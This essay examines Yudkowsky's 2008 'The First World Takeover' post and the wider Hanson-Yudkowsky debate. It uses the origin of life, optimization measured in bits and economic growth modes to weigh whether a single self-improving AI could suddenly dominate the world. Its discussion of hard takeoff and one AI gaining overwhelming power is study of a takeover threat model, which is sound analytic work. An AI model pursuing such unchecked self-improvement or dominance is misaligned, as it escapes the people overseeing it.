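# "The First World Takeover": Yudkowsky's Use of the Origin of Life as a Precedent for Sudden AI Takeoff

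## The 2008 debate and the ideas behind the post

"The First World Takeover" is an essay about the origin of life by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist on artificial intelligence. He posted it on 19 November 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog where he and the economist Robin Hanson were debating how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky argued that the first self-copying molecule took over the world, in the sense that all later life descends from it. He wanted to use this as a precedent for AI. If one small, local event had once changed the course of history with no earlier trend pointing to it, a self-improving AI might do the same.

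Hanson was an associate professor at George Mason University in Virginia and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had spent nine years as a computer researcher before turning to economics. His curriculum vitae, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists degrees in physics and the philosophy of science, followed by a doctorate from Caltech in 1998. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute had published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), on how to design a benevolent AI.

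The easiest place to read the debate is Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a free ebook from MIRI, but its text differs slightly from the blog posts. The editor replaced "Singularity" with "intelligence explosion" in places, so Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008) became "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". The ebook also makes small corrections, such as changing "earthworm" to "roundworm" in the takeover essay. The order of the posts is more misleading than these changes. Yudkowsky wrote the "Optimization" post on 23 June 2008 and Hanson answered it the same day, but the ebook puts both pieces after the November posts, so they look like replies to posts that didn't exist yet. One date also seems wrong, since "AI Go Foom" is dated 10 November but opens with a sentence that Hanson published on the 18th. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky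 AI-Foom Debate* gives the original titles, but in the ebook's order.

### What the two men disputed

On 18 November, the day before the takeover essay, Hanson summarized where he thought he and Yudkowsky stood. Both expected machine intelligence to have an almost unprecedented impact, and both thought it would probably arrive within a century. They differed modestly on how it would arrive. Hanson expected brain emulation, software that reproduces the workings of a real human brain, to come first, and he guessed it would take two to six decades. Yudkowsky thought programmers would more likely get there by writing an AI directly, or "hand-coding" it.

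Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Such an event is usually called a hard takeoff, or "foom". It has to be both fast and local, meaning that one system makes the jump and the rest of the world fails to keep up. Rapid improvement across the AIs of thousands of competing firms would not count, and Hanson did not object to the idea of rapid improvement itself.

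The 10% figure is Hanson's interpretation of Yudkowsky's view, and it is best read as a minimum. In June, a reader had asked Yudkowsky what he would conclude if someone built a general AI without any special care for its values, no major harm followed, and Hanson also proved right about how fast the economy would grow. Yudkowsky replied in the comments under *Optimization and the Singularity* that his model made this so improbable that it would mean he was stupid. This scenario differs from the one Hanson described in November, but the reply suggests that Yudkowsky thought a takeoff was more than 10% likely.

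In the reply that Hanson and Yudkowsky print, Yudkowsky did not dispute the figure. He corrected only the credit, attributing the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a smart mind makes itself smarter and so gets better at making itself smarter, to the British mathematician I. J. Good. Hanson said he knew the idea was older, but complained that earlier accounts were hand-wavy by the standards economists apply to arguments about growth. He wanted to see the best version so that he could criticise it.

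### Engelbart and the "two previous occasions"

The takeover essay grew out of a question Hanson posed on 12 November about UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools help to improve one another. If engineers use tool A to improve tool B, and tool B to improve tool A, both can keep getting better. UberTool planned to keep its improvements to itself and repeat this loop until it could suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He found the historical record discouraging, because such periods of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

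The next day Hanson offered a real case. Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer, had proposed in a 1962 paper that people use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build still better ones. He led a skilled team that followed this plan for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, most of which they had never seen. Hanson thought this group was as well placed as anyone had ever been to pull far ahead of its competitors by using tools to improve tools.

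Engelbart's team displaced nobody. Hanson's *Friendly Teams* (2008) recounts that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that a missing idea was to blame. He argued that even a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart little, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He therefore asked why anyone should believe that a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would improve itself until it took over the world.

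Yudkowsky responded in the comments by asking what distinguished Engelbart from the "two previous occasions" on which a world takeover had succeeded, adding that he did not mean farming or industry. Hanson replied with a link to his earlier post on what makes the winners of a transition pull further ahead of everyone else. A day later, under Hanson's next post, Yudkowsky identified one of the occasions as "human brains taking over". He mainly attributed their success, and Engelbart's failure, to differences in how much each win helps a competitor win again and in how quickly a competitor's output turns back into a better competitor, which he called "recursivity". Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood the term. The other, earlier occasion was the beginning of life, which Yudkowsky made the subject of an essay three days later.

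It is unclear whether Yudkowsky ever refuted the Engelbart case. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, found Yudkowsky more convincing than Hanson overall, but he thought this challenge was a good one and tried out an answer to it. If writing takes up 2% of research time, even a perfect word processor saves only 2%, so the loop in which better word processors lead to better word processors soon ends. If the thinking inside an AI accounts for 90% of the work, cutting the time for that to nothing makes research ten times faster, but the loop then stalls on the remaining tenth. The AI might also find ways to speed up that tenth, but Häggström worried that one could say the same of people with word processors, and he wasn't sure how conclusively Yudkowsky had answered. One possible reply is that better thinking helps with every part of research,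 while a better word processor helps mainly with writing. How much difference that makes depends on the actual numbers, though, and the 2% and 90% are only illustrations.

### Replicators, optimizers and levels

Yudkowsky's argument uses the concept of a replicator, which is anything that causes copies of itself to be made, with occasional errors that later copies inherit. Richard Dawkins popularized the term in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). The errors are as important as the copying, because a molecule that always copied itself perfectly would fill its pond with identical copies and never evolve.

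Yudkowsky uses "optimization process" to mean something that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. His example is a car. If you put its parts together at random, you will almost never get anything that travels, even a cart. An object that serves a traveller's wants as well as a car does is therefore extremely improbable, and the power of an optimization process is its ability to make such objects probable. Human thought and natural selection are both optimization processes, though in natural selection "copies itself more efficiently" takes the place of what the traveller wants. Yudkowsky granted that this is an approximation, since neither people nor evolution pursue a consistent set of goals.

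He then distinguished the object level, the things being optimized, from the meta level, the process that optimizes them. In biology before humans, cats and butterflies belong to the object level, and mutation, selection and sexual recombination to the meta level. A cat is far more complicated than the rule "mutate, recombine, reproduce" that produced it. Genes hardly ever change how selection works, and the few exceptions, such as sex, cells and DNA, are so important that biologists divide the history of life by them. Yudkowsky saw the same arrangement in human history. Science builds on science, but scientists' brains have the same basic parts as those of the first farmers. He called a meta level "protected" when changes on the object level hardly ever alter it. In recursive self-improvement the meta level is not protected, and an optimizer improves the process by which it makes improvements.

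One reader of *Optimization and the Singularity* doubted that the brain is protected at all. The reader pointed out that blind people can learn to find their way by echoes, that their visual cortex takes on the reading of Braille, and that part of the brain grows in taxi drivers. These changes are real, but evolution equipped the brain to make them, and nobody has used them to redesign how brains learn. Yudkowsky's distinction therefore still holds, but as a matter of degree.

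### Measuring optimization in bits

To say how small a target is, Yudkowsky used bits, and Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) has the recipe. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best by the standards of the process in question. Count those at least as good as the outcome it actually reached, and call that number *n*. If there are *N* possible outcomes in all, a random pick does as well with probability *n*/*N*, and the optimization power is

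bits = log₂(*N*/*n*).

If only one outcome in 1,024 is good enough, reaching it takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each further bit halves the chance of reaching such an outcome by luck.

In the takeover essay, Yudkowsky remarked that you would expect to meet something with forty bits of optimization only after looking through a trillion random samples (2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion). A universe full of molecules can supply that many. For a thousand bits, the chance is about one in 10³⁰¹ per sample, and blind search, which starts afresh on every try, will never find such a thing. The observable universe holds roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and if every one of them had made a trillion random tries each second since the Big Bang, the total would still be under 10¹¹⁰.

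Cumulative search, which starts each new try near earlier successes, can easily reach a target that is hopeless for a search that starts over each time. If you toss a thousand coins, the chance that they all come up heads at once is about one in 10³⁰¹. But if you can keep the heads and toss only the tails again, you will finish in about eleven rounds. The example makes cumulative search look easier than it usually is, because each coin shows separately whether it is right, and molecules rarely do.

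The measure has limits, several of which Yudkowsky listed himself. For most real problems nobody can count the outcomes, so the figure is useful as an ideal to reason with but can seldom be calculated. It also depends on what "random" means. A commenter raised a further objection, more important to the dispute with Hanson, that the formula leaves out the number of trials. A process that reaches a forty-bit target in an afternoon gets the same score as one that takes a billion years. Bits can therefore show that natural selection did something chance could not, but a hard takeoff is a claim about speed, and assessing it requires knowing how quickly the bits accumulate.

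### Forecasting from causes

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to forecast something that has never happened. Forecasters who take the outside view predict from similar past cases, while those who take the inside view reason from the causes in the case at hand. Hanson relied on past cases, particularly speed-ups in economic growth. In his 18 November post, "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky explained why he did not.

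Yudkowsky sorted problems by what we know about them. When every part behaves predictably, as with the first moon rocket, engineers can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before. He called this the strong inside view. When a job resembles many earlier jobs and people tend to be too optimistic about it, the outside view does better, and one should expect the usual delays rather than argue that this time is different. He thought that both methods fail when something really new changes the underlying causes, because the record no longer applies (people just end up arguing about which past cases count as similar) and the causes are too poorly understood for calculation. That leaves the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes at work and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only when the support falls heavily on one side.

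His example was Moore's law, the steady doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced that trend. Yudkowsky argued that if better-designed minds running a million times faster replaced them, progress ought to speed up, regardless of the earlier trend. He would not say by how much, or even that growth would stay exponential, since it might rise rapidly to the limits of physics and stop. He would defend a statement like "Things should speed up here", but not a forecast that the doubling time would halve.

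A prediction of "faster" is hard to refute, but it is not enough to establish a hard takeoff, which needs a speed-up large enough, and confined enough to one system, to leave everyone else behind. Hanson was less confident in his trends than Yudkowsky's criticism might suggest. Asked how surprised he would be if the series of past speed-ups failed to continue, he said one or two bits, which means he gave that outcome a probability of between a quarter and a half.

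In the same post, Yudkowsky asked how the two methods had fared when they clashed, and found it hard to think of a case. The next day he turned to the origin of life, a case where extrapolating the trend would have failed badly, though nobody existed then to try either method.

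## Yudkowsky's case: the first replicator as a takeover

In Yudkowsky's account, nothing much happened for about nine billion years after the Big Bang, a period he called the Age of Boredom. Stars formed, and some burned longer or brighter than others, but a long-lived star passed nothing on to later stars. A thing was common either because it formed easily or because it lasted a long time. Yudkowsky guessed that someone stranded on a desert island would find more to look at in the cells of one butterfly than in all the astrophysics beyond Earth.

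The early universe had plenty of hydrogen, but Yudkowsky thought it lacked cumulative search. Rudy Arthur, a computer scientist at the University of Exeter, gives three conditions for this kind of search in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026). The system has to vary at random, some of its states have to last longer than others, and each new state has to be about as durable as the recent ones. The third condition is a kind of memory. Stars vary and some outlast others, but new stars don't build on the designs of earlier ones that lasted.

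Making more random tries helps surprisingly little. Arthur calculates that with a 26-letter alphabet, a billion tries are enough to find one particular string of about six letters. A billion searchers making a billion tries each could find a string of only twelve.

The Age of Boredom ended with the first replicator, though Yudkowsky left open what that was. It might have been a single strand of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA that can both store information and speed up reactions), a crystal in clay, or a "catalytic hypercycle", a ring of chemicals in which each makes the next more likely to form and the last does the same for the first. The hypercycle led him to qualify his picture of a universe drawing from the same lottery every time, since some results had changed the odds of later ones. Long-lived stars made planets more likely, and planets made the ingredients of RNA more likely, but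 nothing in that sequence went back to improve on an earlier result.

### Copies and copying errors

Yudkowsky supposed that the first replicator had a 10⁻³⁰ probability of forming and then made 10¹⁰ copies. He made up both numbers, and said he didn't know whether ten billion copies was too many or too few for a tidal pool. Someone sampling things at random across all planets with tidal pools would then find the replicator's pattern with probability 10⁻²⁰. Copying made the pattern ten billion times more likely to be found, a gain of log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33 bits.

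Copying alone therefore counts as some optimization, but it only makes one existing pattern more common. Yudkowsky thought the copying errors were vastly more important. A faulty copy differs slightly from a pattern that already works. Most such variants are probably worse, but a few copy themselves better and become numerous. Errors in copying them then produce new variants of these better copiers.

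The size of the difference is easiest to see in a toy case. A chance of 10⁻³⁰ is close to the chance of guessing 100 coin tosses in a row, so take 100 two-way choices with one right setting for each. A blind search needs about 10³⁰ tries. Now change one randomly chosen setting at a time, and keep the change unless it makes things worse. A random start has about 50 settings right already. While 50 are wrong, half of all changes help, so the next gain takes two tries on average. When only one is wrong, finding it takes 100. The whole search takes about

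100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) ≈ 450 tries.

Doerr and Doerr (2013), in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*, worked out the exact expectation for this procedure, which comes to about 449.

The same thing happens at the scale of a genome. In *There's plenty of time for evolution*, Wilf and Ewens (2010) imagined 20,000 genes that need replacing, each with a one-in-forty chance of improving in any round. If all of them had to improve in the same round, the wait would be 40²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ rounds, a number with about 32,000 digits. If every improvement stays once it appears, their formula gives a little over 400 rounds.

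Both calculations assume that each right choice helps on its own, as in the example of the thousand coins. Arthur shows what can happen when this isn't true with a word game, in which HEAD is turned into TAIL one letter at a time. If the intermediate steps can be any string of letters, four changes are enough. If every step has to be an English word, the route takes five changes (HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL), and some pairs of words may have no route at all.

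How much this matters depends on how the payoffs are arranged. If the 100 choices pay off only in a fixed order, so that the second is worth nothing until the first is right, the search needs about 5,000 tries, which is still trivial. If they pay off only in blocks of twenty, and only when all twenty are right, it needs more than ten million. If they pay off only when all 100 are right, the search has nothing to build on and again needs about 10³⁰ tries. Cumulative search can therefore work even when the payoffs are awkwardly arranged, but it needs useful intermediate steps. This is not much of a problem for the history of life, which did evolve through such steps, but it becomes one when the argument moves on to AI, where nobody could point to a completed series of them.

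The errors also have to be rare. If settings that are already right keep changing back, the search loses its gains as fast as it makes them, and Arthur shows that above a certain error rate it becomes no better than random guessing. Yudkowsky granted that the first replicators were poor at preserving their gains, as they had no DNA to store information accurately. But he wrote, "In the kingdom of blind chance, the myopic optimization process is king," because he thought a bad search was enough when nothing else was searching.

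### Lightning and rivers

One commenter under the essay called the claim that there had been only blind search before life "nonsense". The commenter argued that optimization already existed, since lightning finds a short path to the ground, rivers find short routes from the mountains to the sea, and cracks spread along the weakest line.

The objection has some force against Yudkowsky's wording. Very few lines drawn at random across a mountain range run downhill all the way to the sea, so a river's course would score a great many bits by his measure, even though nobody has to search a trillion rivers to find one. His distinction between blind and cumulative search is a better defence than the number of bits. Each bolt of lightning follows the same physical laws from a fresh start, so lightning is no better at reaching the ground after a billion years of storms.

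Sorting isn't cumulative search either. Arthur describes a cylinder with a series of ever finer meshes. If you pour in beads of mixed sizes, only the smallest reach the bottom. The cylinder has only sorted beads that were there at the start, although it can seem to have refined them step by step. The weathering of granite into quartz sand works the same way.

Rivers are a harder case, because water deepens the channel that earlier water cut. Arthur argues that cumulative selection needs neither reproduction nor a population, and that a single lottery ticket is enough if its numbers change at random and the right ones stay. A river system might qualify by that standard, in which case Yudkowsky was exaggerating when he said there had been only blind search before the first replicator. But a river can't pass its channel on to a river in another valley, and it only gets better at draining water.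 Replicators pass their accumulated gains on to their copies, and those gains have included eyes, wings and brains. The first replicator was probably as important a break as Yudkowsky thought, but it may not have been the start of search.

### "It's the search"

Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to measure the success of early life by how much of it there was. Any mountain on the young Earth probably weighed far more than all the copies of the first replicator, but the mountain's weight led to nothing. The replicators' material mattered because it carried out the search, and the number of copies showed how well each pattern replicated. If a small device could somehow have calculated how well each pattern would replicate, and then examined patterns similar to the good ones, it would have generated the same information with almost no material.

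Yudkowsky imagined letting the first replicators produce a few tons of themselves, then replacing them all with a few dozen cells from the future, such as an alga and a bacterium, or even a whole roundworm with its 302 neurons. This would greatly reduce the mass of life, but he held that it would move time forward by billions of years, because the new cells contain the results of all the evolutionary search in between. He wrote that production would recover in "a handful of easy doublings". It would take more like fifty or sixty, since a bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, but at one doubling a day that is still only about two months. A commenter pointed out that the worm would starve with no dead plants to eat. The alga would have better prospects because it lives on light.

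The example is persuasive about stored information but less so about how a search should be run, because the replicators could not search without making copies. Two days later, in a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky split the speed of a search into three parts: how good the nearby possibilities are, how many resources the search has, and how efficiently it uses them. He guessed, without doing the mathematics, that evolution speeds up only with the logarithm of population size, and stops speeding up once every nearby mutation is already occurring. If so, extra material does help, but with steeply falling returns, and a population a thousand times larger evolves nowhere near a thousand times faster.

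### In what sense it was a takeover

Yudkowsky meant that the first replicator took over the world in the sense that all later life descends from it, so later history depends very heavily on that one small pattern and hardly at all on the other molecules that happened to be nearby. It didn't take over the Earth by weight, as the crust and the magma beneath it still far outweigh all living things. Nor did it survive in its original form, and Yudkowsky remarked that it was really evolution that took over.

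The first replicator also had no outside partners to share its advantage with. Two firms or two countries, by contrast, can trade improvements, and the one behind can copy the one ahead.

Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim that life will eventually shape the distant stars, so the fate of the whole universe depended on what happened in one tidal pool. He believed Hanson suspected the same. Some commenters doubted it, and one objected that life has so far altered only the surface of a single planet. This claim is a forecast, and the precedent holds without it, because common descent is enough to show that a small local event can determine who the later actors are.

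He also assumed that the winning replicator was probably the first ever to form, not merely the first to spread. His reason was the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of life elsewhere. He thought that if replicators formed easily, life would be common around other stars. Commenters replied that we would also see no sign of life if simple life were common but intelligence rare. They were right that the lack of signs alone can't show which step is improbable.

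### What an observer would have missed

Yudkowsky then imagined a disembodied spirit that had watched the universe up to that moment and knew nothing else. It had seen things become common because they formed easily or because they lasted. Copying itself would be a third way for a thing to become common, and the spirit might find it neat. Yudkowsky doubted that the spirit would foresee amoebas, birds or people. It would more likely expect the molecule to fill its tidal pool and stop there. The idea of a squirrel would strike it as insane, because anything like a squirrel would take ridiculously long to form by accident, and the spirit had never seen improbable things form any other way.

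He concluded that no one could have foreseen what was coming by extrapolating earlier trends. That would have required modeling the causes in enough detail to notice that a new kind of search had begun. In a comment under Hanson's reply, he suggested that such a model might have shown that some patterns had always made others more likely, as stars do with planets, but that the chain had now closed into a cycle for the first time.

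The example is good evidence against relying on trends alone, but much weaker evidence that reasoning from causes would have worked. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have guessed the outcome without hindsight. If the spirit fails with both methods, the only reason the example gives to prefer reasoning from causes is that it could have succeeded in principle.

A reader doubted the parallel for a different reason. The spirit had no concept of what was about to happen, whereas people in 2008 already had several concepts of machine intelligence, and Hanson expected brain emulation to bring a great transition. An event that nobody could have imagined is a poor guide to one that people are already arguing about. Yudkowsky could answer that people can imagine an event and still misjudge its size, and most of his later writing about AI concerned how big the event would be.

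### From the replicator to self-improving AI

The takeover essay contains no argument about AI. Yudkowsky drew the connection in other posts, most explicitly in *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue he wrote a few days later. In it, two observers who have never seen intelligence discuss the first humans. Believer thinks that brains with language will soon design complex machines far faster than evolution can. Skeptic objects that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything like this. Believer cites the first replicator as a precedent for such a break with the past.

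Skeptic accepts the precedent but uses it to argue the opposite. The long record left by the replicators shows that optimization is slow, taking millions of years to climb through a search space, and Skeptic sees no reason brains should be different. Believer replies that natural selection was only the first optimization process and started by accident, while brains are the product of a very long period of selection. Skeptic objects that the best these brains have managed so far is a handaxe, which hardly compares with a dividing cell. Skeptic also asks how brains would make anything without ribosomes, the machinery cells use to build proteins.

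The joke is that Believer is also far too cautious. His boldest prediction is that in a billion years, more highly evolved brains may design a thousand-part machine in as little as ten years.

Readers know how the story of the humans ended, so Skeptic can't win. One could write a similar dialogue, with an equally eloquent Believer, about a revolution that never happened. When a reader asked how the piece was anything more than a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it was one and said that if it proved anything, the debate would be over. He wanted it to counter what he called absurdity bias, the habit of dismissing a prediction because it sounds ridiculous. He also said he chose his analogies using knowledge they didn't contain. The dialogue is fair on those terms, since it can make a sudden change easier to take seriously, but it has no bearing on how likely the change is.

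Skeptic's point about slowness needs an answer that doesn't depend on hindsight. Yudkowsky had given one in his June post on optimization. He argued that natural selection and human thought have both worked with an almost fully protected meta level, meaning that their results barely change how the optimizing process itself works. He compared this to someone jumping from island to island, where each good island tends to lie near a better one. The jumper goes faster as the islands improve but never gets better legs. An AI that could understand and rewrite its own design would also be improving its legs, which he thought would break with everything since the first replicator.

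He tried to show what difference this makes in a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky include. If a labourer pushes a wheelbarrow at a constant speed *c*, the distance it has travelled, *x*, grows along a straight line. Now suppose the speed is proportional to the distance already covered. The two cases are

d*x*/d*t* = *c*, so *x* = *x*₀ + *ct*

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, so *x* = *x*₀e^(*kt*)

and the second is exponential growth. This is what he meant by folding a graph in on itself: the output of the process becomes its speed.

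Whether the loop produces an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps in finding the next one. Yudkowsky later identified this as the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), under the name "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If the speed grows only with the square root of *x*, then *x* grows roughly as the square of time, which is fast but not explosive. If the speed grows with the square of *x*, then *x* reaches infinity in the equation at a finite date, so something would have to stop the growth before then.

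In June 2008, Yudkowsky drew his evidence on those returns from human evolution. People often suggested to him that each equal step in intelligence might need exponentially more rewriting than the last. He answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and that each step didn't seem to have taken them exponentially longer. This is suggestive, but nobody has a unit for measuring the steps, and the returns evolution got from changing primate brains may differ greatly from those an AI would get from changing its code. He called the argument analogical and good at best for qualitative predictions.

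He also expected a threshold below which an AI would understand too little of its own design to gain anything from being able to rewrite it, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from permission to redesign its brain. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. If each splitting atom causes on average 0.9994 further splits, the reaction dies away. With one more layer of bricks, the figure in Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI would not follow such a smooth curve, because nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. Readers noticed a more serious problem with the comparison, which was that Fermi had calculated beforehand which layer would sustain the reaction,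 while Yudkowsky had no model for calculating his threshold.

Yudkowsky drew a narrower comparison with the first replicator than his critics sometimes allowed. On the day he published the takeover essay, he wrote in the comments under Hanson's reply that the dawn of life was the only event he would compare with the move to recursive self-improvement. He said he used the comparison only to answer the question "How large an event?", and he ruled out any extrapolation from one case to the other. In his view, a self-improving AI would be new in the way replication once was, but would not otherwise resemble it.

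On this reading, the precedent gives no basis for estimating the date, probability or speed of the next break. The first takeover was sudden only as a change in kind, and its replicators took billions of years to produce a squirrel. The precedent indicates how large the next break would be only if removing the protected meta level is as deep a change as the start of cumulative search was, and Yudkowsky had to rely on his argument about recursion to support that claim.

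## Hanson's case: growth records, leakage and tested abstractions

In his first comment on the takeover essay, which he and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson said he couldn't imagine Yudkowsky really thought him to disagree with anything important in it. As a small correction, he said life had more likely than not begun before the Earth formed, so the uneventful period may have been much shorter than nine billion years, though this hardly mattered. Yudkowsky said he had expected Hanson to agree with the history but perhaps not with its interpretation or emphasis. Hanson replied that twenty-one years of marriage had taught him not to pick fights about emphasis when clearer disagreements were available.

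He could accept the history because it didn't commit him to much. Tyrrell, the reader who had objected that people could already foresee machine intelligence, granted only that an unforeseen change would probably come from a small local event, as life did. Another reader guessed that Yudkowsky would answer that no past trend involved minds modifying their own intelligence, which was the core of Yudkowsky's argument about recursion.

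### Which abstractions to trust

Hanson published "Abstraction, Not Analogy" on the same day as the takeover essay, objecting to Yudkowsky's contrast between surface analogies and deep causes. An abstraction keeps some details of a thing and drops the rest, and Hanson thought the details worth keeping depend on the question. You need a hammer's length, the mass of its head and the share of energy lost in recoil to work out how hard it hits, but you need its texture and colours to decide whether it would look good on a wall. Neither set of features is always the deep one, since a hammer and a mask with matching colours are alike for a decorator but not for someone packing a toolkit.

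Hanson thought the study of innovation and economic growth offered the right abstractions for machine intelligence. He redescribed Yudkowsky's scenario in those terms, as a mostly autonomous system, whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge, suddenly growing faster because a feedback channel has widened. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing ideas about such systems on real cases. Yudkowsky had developed his own abstractions, which few other analysts had adopted.

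Yudkowsky answered the next day in "Whence Your Abstractions?". He regarded an abstraction as a boundary that people draw around things they expect to behave alike. Anyone who puts human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI inside one boundary, and calls them all "singularities", has assumed most of the conclusion. He contrasted two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. You can note that Socrates is human and that humans who drink hemlock die. Or you can study his biochemistry and work out that the coniine in hemlock will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles, even if you have never seen that happen. Yudkowsky wanted to forecast AI in the second way. He also noted that Hanson's examples all involved examining the hammer itself, and that none involved drawing conclusions about hammers by grouping them with other things, as Hanson was doing with AI.

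Economics had more to offer here than Yudkowsky had assumed. A few days later he wrote that economists mostly treat discoveries as coming from outside their models, and he invited correction. Commenters told him about "endogenous growth" theory, which tries to explain productivity improvements from within the economy, and he added a note to the post. But economists had tested their ideas on economies run by people with roughly the same brains. Those tests are a good reason to start from growth economics, but a much weaker reason to expect its regularities to hold if those brains changed.

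### Growth modes

Hanson based his main forecast on the record of economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divided human history into growth modes, long eras in which population or output doubled at a roughly steady rate. During about two million years of hunting and gathering, the population rose from some ten thousand to four million, doubling about every quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. World output now doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming populations did. If another transition follows the pattern, growth will speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and Hanson expected the economy to double in a week to a month.

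That range doesn't follow from the numbers beside it. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. The likely source of the shorter times is an earlier paper, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which has a faster industrial mode. Hanson took 54 estimates of world output, reaching back to two million BC, and joined the modes with the formula

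C = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*),

where *x* is the old mode, *y* is the new one, and *a* sets how sharply one gives way to the other. At *a* = 1 the two simply add up, and at very high values the economy switches at once to the faster mode. Farming came out at 2.4, a fairly sharp change. Industry came out at 0.094, a change so gradual that the new mode would not outweigh the old until about 2020. Once free of the old economy, it would double output every 6.3 years, and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times then give doubling times of nine days to five and a half weeks.

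| Mode | Doubling time in the 2008 article | Doubling time in the 1998 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brains | not given | 34 million years |
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 900 years | 909 years |
| Industry | about 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode (forecast) | a week to a month | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The fit was good, with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for a single ever-accelerating curve that reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson had only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC: ten thousand people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. Both lie close to one steady curve, but two points are too few to rule out speed-ups and slowdowns. The forecast of the next jump is based on two earlier jumps in human growth, or three if the change from growing brains to growing populations counts.

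Hanson extended the list further back in the 2008 article, though he called the older entries very speculative. He put the growth of animal brains before hunting, and before that the growth of the universe, from shortly after the Big Bang to the first animals. Life began partway through this earliest era, but Hanson did not count its origin as the start of a new growth mode. His list therefore omits the event that Yudkowsky considered the first great break in history, which makes the list a poor guide to how large a break can be.

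Hanson also had an economic explanation for why growth usually stays steady. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a huge improvement in one of them improves the tractor only a little. The world economy has far more parts, and single inventions, even computers, hardly ever change its growth rate because they would have to improve nearly everything at once. Hanson thought machines that could do human work might have such a broad effect, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Firms could build thinking machines far faster than parents and schools can produce workers, and the cost of computing had long been falling much faster than the economy was growing.

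On this account, the economy could double every month even if no machine became smarter than a person or improved itself. Hanson predicted explosive growth but not a hard takeoff, which is a separate prediction.

Yudkowsky complained in June that Hanson was drawing the wrong graph, plotting results against time and leaving out the power of the minds producing them. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, Yudkowsky could believe in a doubling time of about seven years. But he thought a month was far too slow for an AI that rewrote itself and thought millions of times faster than people, and it seemed absurd to him to give the same figure for both. Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional. He didn't know which innovation would come next, and he didn't claim that all of them would produce the same growth rate. This is a fair defence, but it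 means the forecast was never specifically about self-improving AI.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which past events belong in the comparison. In a later post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called this problem "reference class tennis". One critic had grouped the intelligence explosion with all beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry and predicted an enormous speed-up.

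Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, had proposed another group, "genetic takeovers", as the right precedents. The term comes from a 1982 book by A. G. Cairns-Smith, who suggested that life began with minerals and that its present genetic material took over later. Tyler argued that farming and industry were ideas that people passed to one another, whereas AI would replace brains, which are products of DNA. He wrote that using farming to predict AI was like trying to predict the properties of neutron stars by looking at gold and lead.

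Hanson replied that one should collect all the relevant data and then see which cases can be dropped without changing the result, rather than start by choosing the "right" data. Tyler would therefore do better to add his takeovers than to discard farming and industry. Tyler said he had not asked to discard anything. Hanson's rule works well when there are many cases. With only four or five, people can't determine statistically which ones matter and have to rely on their views about causes, which is where Hanson and Yudkowsky already differed.

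In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson looked for ways to check his model against the past. He reasoned that if foraging was one long mode, then human behaviour should not have gone through a comparable revolution about 50,000 years ago, though many had suggested that it did. He cited supporting archaeological work, including evidence that hunters in South Africa were making stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought. This helps to rule out an extra transition, but it would also fit a history in which growth accelerated continuously, without distinct modes. One reader was more bothered by the forecast itself, and pointed out that if growth took off in 2130, most of Hanson's readers would not live to see him proved right.

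### The fossil test

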